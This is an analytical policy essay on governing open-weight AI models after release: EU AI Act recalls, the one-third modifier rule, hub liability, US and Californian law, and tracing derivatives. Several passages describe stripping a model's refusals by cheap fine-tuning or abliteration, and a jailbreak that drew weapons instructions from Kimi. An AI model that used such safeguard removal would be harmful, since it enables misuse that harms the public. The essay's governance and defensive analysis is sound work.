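Z.ai took its main precautions before it released the weights. In August it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. Tom's Hardware's article about Anthropic's report quotes no reply from Z.ai, and the company did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. Z.ai could still have put CAISI's and Irregular's results on its download page, where new users would see them.

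Hugging Face is known to have removed one derivative in early October, within days of Anthropic's report. It gave no reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the report prompted the removal. Stokel-Walker found that by 11 November that derivative's maker was advertising an unrestricted version of a newer Kimi model, and other makers were offering hacking models based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Removing every GLM-5.3 derivative would therefore still have left people with alternatives, though V4.1 Flash was much weaker at building exploits in Anthropic's tests.

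In late October The Straits Times still described GLM-5.3 as available to download. Removing Z.ai's original from Hugging Face would have been a much larger step than removing a derivative, because companies were using the original for ordinary programming and for defence.

CAISI tests models but does not regulate them, and its assessments do not oblige anyone to act. A US order like the one on Fable 5 would have worked only if a company in China had chosen to comply.

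Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already encouraged organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI in their defence, and AISI had repeated this general advice in July. It was sensible whether or not Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's results made it more urgent, especially for web browsers and for devices that seldom receive updates.

### Too late, or in time to prepare

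The warnings came too late to limit access, if that was their purpose. Publishing them on 29 August would hardly have been better, because people start copying weights as soon as they are released. To limit access, CAISI would have needed to test the model during the hold and persuade Z.ai to extend it.

Before GLM-5.3 was released, a commentary in Lawfare argued that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended that governments concentrate on tightening security. GLM-5.3 supports the prediction that strong hacking models will spread, but it needs eight expensive processors, which a typical desktop computer doesn't have.

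The commentary understates the value of delay. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public starting in April, and the selected defenders who had access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone still has to write fixes and get people to install them, but these defenders had over four months to work before attackers could download comparable weights for free.

In July, AISI had tried to estimate this head start. It gave 70 short hacking tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with five attempts at each task, and compared their scores with those of older closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to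 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

AISI trusted the longer test less because it used fewer simulated networks than there were short tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated what they could do.

Adding 4 to 7 months to Mythos Preview's April release gives a range of August to November, and GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end. AISI had cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump, so the estimate was not strictly a forecast. But a security manager who read it in July had good reason to prepare for such a model by the end of August. Z.ai then announced the release two weeks in advance.

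The September reports were more useful for convincing people than for alerting them. A manager who asks for money to replace old equipment will have a stronger case with a finding from a government laboratory than with a Chinese company's claims about its own product. Anthropic's example of an eight-hour exploit also gives that manager a concrete target of installing important browser fixes within hours. Neither report helps much with a device whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes, which the owner may have to disconnect or replace.

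CAISI and AISI could warn people earlier if developers let them test a model before publishing the weights. Z.ai was already choosing outside partners for GLM-5.3 and could have included a government institute. A Chinese company may be reluctant to give a US agency early access to its best hacking model, particularly if the agency might use the results to argue for restrictions. It might accept AISI more readily. AISI and CAISI published their work on Kimi K3 only a week after the model's launch.

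## Recall orders under the EU AI Act, and the gaps in other laws

CAISI could publish its findings about GLM-5.3, but it could not order Z.ai or anyone else to act on them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has more power under the EU AI Act. It can ask a developer to recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. But the Act does not explain how a developer could recall files from other people's computers, and it places few duties on people who copy or alter a model after release.

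### What the Commission can ask for

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a model's provider, usually the developer, to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Any request must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The clause on recall does not repeat this condition, so the Commission could argue that it may ask for a recall without evaluating the model first. A provider could reply that a recall is more drastic and should require at least as much evidence.

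Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can instead make the offer binding and close the matter.

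To get evidence, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also ask for documents under Article 91. It could download and test an open-weight model without the provider's help, but it would still need the provider for internal test results and training details.

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can report a suspected breach through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. A university researcher who finds a dangerous capability is not a downstream provider, so this channel isn't meant for them. They would have to find another way to interest the scientific panel or the Commission's AI Office in the finding.

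The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply. This extra year covers DeepSeek's R1 but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cut-off. No request under Article 93 has become public since enforcement began, but the article does not require the Commission to announce one, so it could have approached a provider privately.

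### Who counts as a provider

Under Article 3, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. Under Article 2, the provider can be based anywhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act can therefore apply to a Chinese company that offers its weights to Europeans, though a fine would be hard to collect if the company had no assets in Europe.

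A hub does not become a provider merely by storing somebody else's model. The Act's "distributor" category covers only AI systems, meaning working products such as chatbots, and not the models inside them. If the Commission asked Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.3, the request would not bind Hugging Face or an inference provider. People who upload models as a hobby may also fall outside the Act, because it covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

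Some well-known models are probably too small for these rules. Under the indicative test in the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or images. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total was about 5 × 10²², or about half the threshold. Article 93 would therefore probably not have helped anyone who wanted that model recalled.

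*Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the provider publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. The other two still apply because, according to *Recital 104*, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on. A provider with this exemption can still receive a request under Article 93.

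The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller one. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission expects this work to continue after release, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that learned of a serious finding would have to take it into account, even if the provider could no longer control the copies others had downloaded.

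The duty to report serious incidents covers only events that lead to harm, such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, because Article 3 defines the term that way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, an AI security company, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back. The demonstration would not count as a serious incident under the Article 3 definition because it harmed nobody.

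The Commission's guidelines also measure systemic risk against the most advanced models of the time, not against a fixed level of ability. A model can fall behind them without becoming less dangerous. In a few years, the provider of an old open-weight model might argue that the Act's strictest duties no longer apply, even if people are still using the model to attack computers that nobody has updated.

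### What recall could mean

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its deactivation. Withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Article 93 applies both terms to models, but the Act defines them only for AI systems.

If the same definitions apply, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt to get copies back or disabled, even if most users kept theirs. It could delete its download page, switch off its own hosted service, and ask hubs and inference providers to stop offering the model. It could also tell users to delete their files, and write to those whose addresses it had. The provider might end users' permission if it had used a restrictive licence, but not if it had used the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. A gated model would be easier to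 recall in this sense than one that people had downloaded anonymously.

The Commission could instead insist that a recall succeeds only when the copies stop working. No provider of an ordinary open-weight model could then comply. A provider would have a good defence against a fine, because failing to do the impossible is neither intentional nor negligent. The Commission might answer that publishing the weights was itself negligent, but that would be a complaint about the provider's testing before release, which the Commission could pursue under Article 55 without asking for a recall.

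The Commission would do better to list the steps it wants and set a deadline for each. A provider could prove that it had written to 20 hosts within two days, but it could never prove that nobody still had the model. As Özcan and colleagues point out, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already acknowledges that developers struggle to monitor misuse of open weights, and it stresses safeguards before release and clear warnings to those who build on the model.

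### The one-third rule for modifiers

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines are not binding, so the one-third figure is not a fixed limit.

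For example, an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, so the open-source exemption does not apply. A modifier would reach the threshold of one-third of the original training compute at 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice would need about 6.9 million hours for this. At $2 an hour, the modification would cost roughly $14 million.

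Removing refusals takes far less computation. Training needs about six operations for each parameter and each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸, operations. The one-third mark is about 2.4 million times higher. Abliteration can take even less computation than fine-tuning, because it can edit the weights directly after running a small number of test prompts.

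Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 cost more, a reported $4,400. That would buy 2,200 hours on the same chips, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is roughly 1/3,000 of the threshold. A modifier may not know how much computing went into the original model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* describes fallback thresholds for this case: one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Anthropic's alteration would reach about a tenth of the lower threshold.

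The rule suits a company that spends millions of dollars making a model more capable. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold. There is a good reason to set it high, since a small firm that adapted a model for Estonian legal documents might otherwise have to meet the same duties as a large AI developer. But the threshold is based on computing, and people can remove a safeguard with very little of it. The threshold is also higher for modifications of larger models, where the danger may be greatest.

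*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot". It cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending under $0.20. The problem therefore also affects closed models, but their developers can inspect what customers submit for fine-tuning and shut down a customer's altered model.

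The one-third rule is only a guide, so the Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, regardless of the compute used. A modifier would reply that it had relied on the Commission's own threshold, and that the dangerous knowledge was already in the model. Even if the Commission won, it might gain little, because a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. A company selling access to an altered model would be a more promising target than an anonymous uploader.

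Gomes also mentions the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which can make a business pay when a defective product, including software, harms someone. This might make companies more careful about using altered models. But a victim would have to connect the harm to a particular product, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Notices to hubs under the Digital Services Act

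The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, does place duties on hubs. Article 16 requires a hosting service to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address. The host must handle the report promptly and fairly, and give the uploader reasons if it restricts the content. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

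These duties can help with a dangerous model only if the model is illegal. The law defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, "in itself or in relation to an activity". A weights file is information, so a model could qualify. But a model is not illegal merely because it can explain how to write malware, just as a chemistry book is not illegal merely because it describes poisons. A researcher who reported Z.ai's original GLM-5.3 would have to identify a law that its publication broke.

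Criminal law is more likely to cover a derivative made for crime. An EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise the distribution of programs designed or adapted mainly for such attacks, if the distributor intends them to be used for those crimes. Uploading a model described as a tool for building ransomware might meet that test, but uploading the same weights with a description about authorised security testing probably would not, unless other evidence showed that the uploader intended the model for crime.

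Hugging Face would often find this hard to judge. A notice counts as giving a host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a sexual image of a child would usually meet this test, but a 60-page report on a model's ability to plan a cyberattack might not. Hugging Face can remove a lawful model under its own policy, but the Digital Services Act does not require it to, which leaves the regulatory gap that Gorwa and Veale identified.

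The law does not require hosts to search everything they store, so people must report each copy separately. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. Hugging Face, with about 18 million users worldwide, appears to fall well below that threshold.

There is also a gap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. A recall request to a developer would not automatically make other people's copies of the model illegal. If the Commission asked OpenAI to recall gpt-oss, someone could send Hugging Face the request as evidence that the model was dangerous, but Hugging Face would still have to decide whether a copy uploaded by someone else broke any law.

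### Bans on intimate images

The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate imagery goes further than a duty to remove pictures. According to Mayer Brown, it covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The ban comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and was published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

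The ban forbids providers from placing a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content. It also forbids them from supplying a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A provider can therefore break the law without advertising its product as a nudification tool. Nearly all the image-editing apps that AI Forensics examined on Hugging Face lacked a filter, and the ban could affect many of them if their makers supply them commercially.

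The ban applies to AI systems, so it is harder to apply to a bare model file. Under the Act, a model is a component of an AI system and needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become one. A likeness model on Hugging Face has no interface and needs a separate image generator. A regulator could argue that its uploader was supplying part of a prohibited system, but an app that takes a photograph and returns a nude picture would be a much easier case. The app's host can also switch it off, so a recall would have a real effect.

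The ban also forbids deployers from using a system to make this material. Article 3's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would therefore not be a deployer under the AI Act, though national criminal law may still apply.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

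A woman who found a fake nude of herself in a public gallery could use that law against the gallery. It would not help her remove the likeness model that produced the picture, because the model is not an intimate image. It also would not require the maker of an editing app to add a filter. The law's duty to search for identical copies still goes beyond what the Digital Services Act requires.

### California's shutdown duty and incident reports

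California came close to requiring developers to be able to switch off their models when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping a model's training and the operation of any copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had agreed to limit the requirement to those copies and derivatives after open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies.

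If a developer had published its weights, the shutdown duty would have covered the copies on its own servers but not downloaded ones. This limit was realistic, but it excluded the copies that would matter most after a serious finding. The bill addressed those copies before release by requiring developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. A fine-tuned copy generally still counted as a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Before release, the original developer would therefore have had to consider versions modified to remove refusals, which the EU's one-third rule does not itself require.

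Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power, but the veto meant that the bill's duties did not apply to large models either.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does not require developers to shut down or recall models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The model in the EU example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would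 fall below SB 53's threshold.

SB 53 would probably not cover most findings about open-weight models either. Its list of critical incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An outside researcher's proof that a model can help make a weapon would not count unless someone had used the model to cause harm. The law sets up a way to report critical incidents to California, but it does not require anyone to assess warnings that might prevent them.

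### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 the Trump administration threatened to act against Chinese AI companies, mainly because it believed they were copying American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that sanctions and "Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List.

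The Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a listed company. It could stop Moonshot from buying American chips, but it would not stop an American from downloading Moonshot's weights. Sanctions might stop American companies from paying Moonshot for its hosted service, and could make them nervous about using its models at all.

Officials had also considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report described in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Such a rule could reach many banks and software firms, which are used to following the law, but a criminal with a downloaded model would be much less likely to obey it.

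Whether a model was copied is also a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Two prominent commentators, one of them OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. Uren also cites an unnamed source close to the administration, who claims that leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open weights every three to five months. The laboratories may sincerely fear misuse, but they would also gain from losing cheaper competitors.

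More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Support later grew to over 230 companies and organisations. Many signatories build products on free models or sell the chips that run them, so they had as much commercial interest in the outcome as the laboratories did.

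Anthropic did not sign the letter. After critics accused the company of supporting a ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a published statement. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The letter claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, but Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, according to CBS News. His position would allow most open releases but could stop a particular one before publication.

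In August the administration's new voluntary review of powerful models apparently excluded open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposed a general ban on them but called this exclusion a mistake. He pointed out that Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version of Muse Spark, a closed model that had reached an outside company's systems during testing. Testing the closed version thoroughly and skipping the open one would make little sense.

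MacCarthy also wants a ban on any model that fails a mandatory review. He argues that people usually get weights from a hub or run them on rented servers, and that a US order could reach both. He compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. A ban would probably reduce casual use, and could stop American cloud companies from serving a dangerous model. But weights, unlike guns, can be copied freely, and the LLaMA torrent spread without a hub or a cloud company. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach companies abroad and proposes cooperation with China on narrow, shared dangers.

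China may have its own reasons to restrict these models. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on AI technology, including open weights. Uren suspected that the period of frequent, highly capable releases was ending, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about five weeks later. A Chinese restriction before release would apply directly to the developer, which no American order could do.

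In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, proposes dividing responsibility differently, so that each party answers for the choices it controls. A developer would be responsible for testing a model and deciding to release it, a hub for checking files and showing where they came from, and a product's maker for what the model can access and do. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only if publication would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point.

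This principle handles refusal-stripped models better than the one-third rule, because someone who removes a safeguard controls that choice even if the removal costs 20 cents. It would also give hubs and inference providers duties that match what they can do. But it helps less when no one who can be reached controls the dangerous copy, and his test for blocking a release would depend on a forecast.

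He also describes how Drupal handles security flaws. People report them privately to its security team, which prepares a fix and then publishes it with an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. Drupal does not control its users' websites either, but people who find a flaw know where to report it, and site owners know where to look for the warning.

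## Tracing derivatives and sending one warning to every host

Drupal's security team can reach site owners with a single advisory, but a finding about an open-weight model may affect hundreds of derivatives with different names, makers and hosts. Somebody has to identify those derivatives and work out who can act on them. Researchers have designed several methods for tracing a model's derivatives and a standard report that could go to many organisations at once.

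### One report for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a US nonprofit that helps catalogue software flaws, had 53. Anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to their competitors.

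They therefore built FLARE-AI, a free reporting system that continues work Longpre and others published in 2025. It accepts reports of flaws that have not yet harmed anyone, which legal duties to report incidents mostly don't cover. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities and ends the report there, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else fills in up to about 30 fields, 6 of them required, to identify the affected system and classify the flaw and its likely harms.

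The software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read. It suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the reporter chooses which of them get the file.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of a model and how the reporter reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. A report on an open-weight model would need different details, such as the file's digital fingerprint, the base model, and whether anyone had compressed or fine-tuned it. If a report names only "Llama 3.3", the recipient can't tell whether the flaw is in Meta's release or in a derivative.

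Warnings would also have to go to hubs and inference providers. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, and one of the lead authors works there. But Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so the system does not yet handle the main difficulty with open weights.

### Safe harbour and a coordinating body

Longpre and colleagues also want a safe harbour for researchers, which would protect them from legal action if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. This matters most with closed models, whose developers can close a researcher's account. Nobody can cut off a researcher who has downloaded a model under the Apache licence, but one who makes Llama write attack code as a test may not know whether that breaches Meta's licence. A developer's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law, so researchers who test image generators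 for abuse material would need the state to grant them protection.

When a flaw in ordinary software affects several companies, bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contact the companies and try to agree on when to publish. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes similar centres for AI that would send out reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to everything about cybersecurity.

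Subscriptions would be particularly useful for open-weight models. An inference provider running an obscure Llama derivative could sign up for Llama warnings even if neither Meta nor the person who found the flaw knew the provider existed. A centre could also check each report once, so that each host wouldn't have to. Such a centre could have passed on the Stanford researchers' recommendation about Stable Diffusion 1.5.

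A centre could not force its subscribers to act. It would also need subscribers in China, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, mainly from North American and European organisations, and none of the seven AI companies they list as developers is Chinese.

### Family trees built from uploaders' labels

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its base model in the page's metadata. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these labels to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. Some families go down nearly 40 generations. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original and 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these derive directly from IBM's model, of which five are fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the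 18 have derivatives of their own. If IBM discovered a flaw in Granite 3.1, it could use the tree to find the makers of all 146 derivatives.

The trees contain only relationships that uploaders have recorded. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Some of the others are original models with no parent to name, but many uploaders leave the field blank. A maker who wants to hide a model's origin can also leave it blank or enter a false name.

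Even with accurate labels, a search for a model's derivatives can miss related models. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families because neither was made from the other. If the developer had trained both on the same illegal images, a search for one model's derivatives would not find the other.

A warning on the original model's page is also unlikely to spread to the pages of its derivatives on its own. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the description on its page, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated. A maker who relies on a template will probably not copy a safety notice into the card or come back months later to add one.

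Private copies never appear in these trees. Horwitz and colleagues note that companies and research laboratories privately hold many more models than the public hubs contain.

### Comparing weights

A hub can also look for derivatives by comparing models' weights, which works even when the uploader has left the label blank. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, measure how far apart two models' weights are in each layer and average the results. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the family tree.

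Distance alone does not show which model came first, so Horwitz and colleagues also measure how many of a model's weights have extreme values. This number tends to rise during broad early training and fall during later specialisation, so the specialised model with fewer extreme values is probably the derivative. An algorithm combines both measurements to find the most likely tree.

Casper and colleagues point out that mapping a whole hub this way would take millions of comparisons, and that thousands of new models arrive daily. A warning about one flawed model requires much less work, because the hub could compare its other models with that one alone and skip any with a different architecture (arrangement of layers).

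But the method was designed for models with a single parent, so it does not handle merges. It also misses distilled models, because distillation does not copy any weights. A maker can alter the weights to disguise their origin. Any such test will produce some false matches, so a hub should treat a match as a reason to contact the maker, not as sufficient grounds for removal.

### Watermarks

A developer can make a model easier to recognise by adding a watermark before release. Some watermarks are small patterns in the weights, while others are unusual responses to particular inputs. Either kind could help the developer find copies with missing labels or misleading names.

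According to Casper and colleagues, compressing, fine-tuning, merging or pruning a model (deleting some of its weights) can make current watermarks undetectable. People do all of these for ordinary reasons, so a watermark may disappear even if nobody is trying to remove it. Tse and colleagues still see some value in watermarks and weight comparison because they make a model's origin harder to hide.

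Watermarks also can't help trace copies of a model that its developer released without one. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or similar tracing methods in the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, though some developers may use them without saying so.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a model that has 1,000 public derivatives (all numbers here are invented). The developer can find the 70% that have a correct base-model label, or 700. It can reach the owners of 80% of those, or 560. The owners of half of those rebuild them from a corrected version after the warning, which fixes 280. The other 720 public derivatives keep the flaw, as does every private copy.

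The table shows what happens if one step works perfectly and the other rates stay the same.

| Change | Labelled correctly | Owner reachable | Fixed | Public derivatives not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 560 | 280 | 720 |
| Every label is correct | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| Every labelled model has a reachable owner | 700 | 700 | 350 | 650 |
| Every reachable owner acts | 700 | 560 | 560 | 440 |

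Getting owners to act makes the largest difference because that step has the lowest success rate. Among smaller improvements, raising the share of owners who act from 50% to 60% fixes 56 more models, while raising the share of models with labels by ten percentage points fixes 40 more. The figure of 400 for perfect labels is optimistic because it assumes that people who left the label blank would be as easy to reach and as willing to help as those who filled it in.

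Real owners might act less than half the time. A hobbyist who compressed a model two years ago may no longer read messages about it, and somebody who removed a model's refusals on purpose will not want them back. Owners may also have to wait for others to act first. If a company corrects its fine-tuned model, anyone who published compressed copies of it must then make new ones.

A hub can stop distributing a model without the owner's cooperation. In the example, it could disable all 700 labelled derivatives on the day of the warning and restore each one when its maker showed it was safe. This would reach more models than in any row of the table, though only on that hub. It would also punish makers whose models no longer had the flaw.

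### Why each derivative needs its own test

Fine-tuning or compressing a model can remove a flaw, leave it in place or make it worse. Suppose the original model gives useful help with attacks on industrial control systems. Training it further on legal documents may make it less helpful with such attacks, because narrow training can weaken a model's other skills. Compressing it may change little. A security company that trains it on examples of real attacks will probably make it more helpful with them.

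Laufer and colleagues' family trees can't show which of these has happened. The researchers found that related models resemble one another, but they compared descriptions and metadata, not what the models can do. Whoever sends a warning should therefore tell makers that their model may have the flaw and explain how to check.

Makers of derivative models can easily test for a flaw such as a tendency to insult people, because the warning can include the test questions. But a test for help with weapons might show people how to get that help, so the coordinating body or the hub would have to run it for the makers. Casper and colleagues regard testing thousands of models at a reasonable cost as an unsolved problem.

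Family trees of models might help testers decide where to start. Horwitz and colleagues studied a family of about 17,500 models derived from Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had known scores on a truthfulness test. They estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the model's nearest relatives, and this worked surprisingly well. A hub could test a few hundred derivatives for a flaw and then concentrate on the branches where it appeared. This would probably miss a model whose maker had changed it in some unusual way, so it would not show that any individual derivative was free of the flaw.

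### Model cards and responsibility

When a derivative fails its test, its page often does not make clear who should act. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that a model card can inform people but cannot "allocate responsibility" between the original developer and those who build on its work.

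Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety-related content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy listing forbidden uses. These models are unusually well documented, since Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of all models on the site. Chae and colleagues identified safety content largely by searching for keywords, so a card could count even if it contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful text.

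Chae and colleagues propose three layers of documents:

- A safety card would say which earlier models and data shaped the model, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in realistic tests of misuse.
- A standard acceptable-use policy would list what users may not do.
- A licence written for open-weight models would make that policy legally binding.

A model's usage policy and licence can contradict each other. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the model cards do not mention the policy.

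The safety card would be the most useful layer for tracing derivatives, because it would record a model's ancestry in more detail than the current base-model field. Chae and colleagues also suggest software that would carry this information over automatically when somebody fine-tunes or re-uploads a model, which would be better than relying on makers to copy it.

The licence looks weaker. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that copyright may not protect model weights. Laufer and colleagues also found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass its terms on with any derivative, but makers of Gemma derivatives who changed the licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

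The three layers mostly restrict what users may do with a model and do not establish who must act when someone finds a new flaw. The proposed licence could also require anyone who publishes a derivative to keep a working contact address, pass warnings on to people who build on their model, and retest it or take it down. Many publishers would ignore these duties, but a hub would have a clear rule to enforce.

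### Objections to warning everyone

A small host may have no one to read the reports. Longpre and colleagues accept that machine-readable reports favour large organisations, which have the resources to connect them to their own systems. Subscriptions would reduce the burden by sending each host only reports about models it offers. The coordinating body should also send a plain email explaining what to do, and check serious findings before asking a volunteer to act on them.

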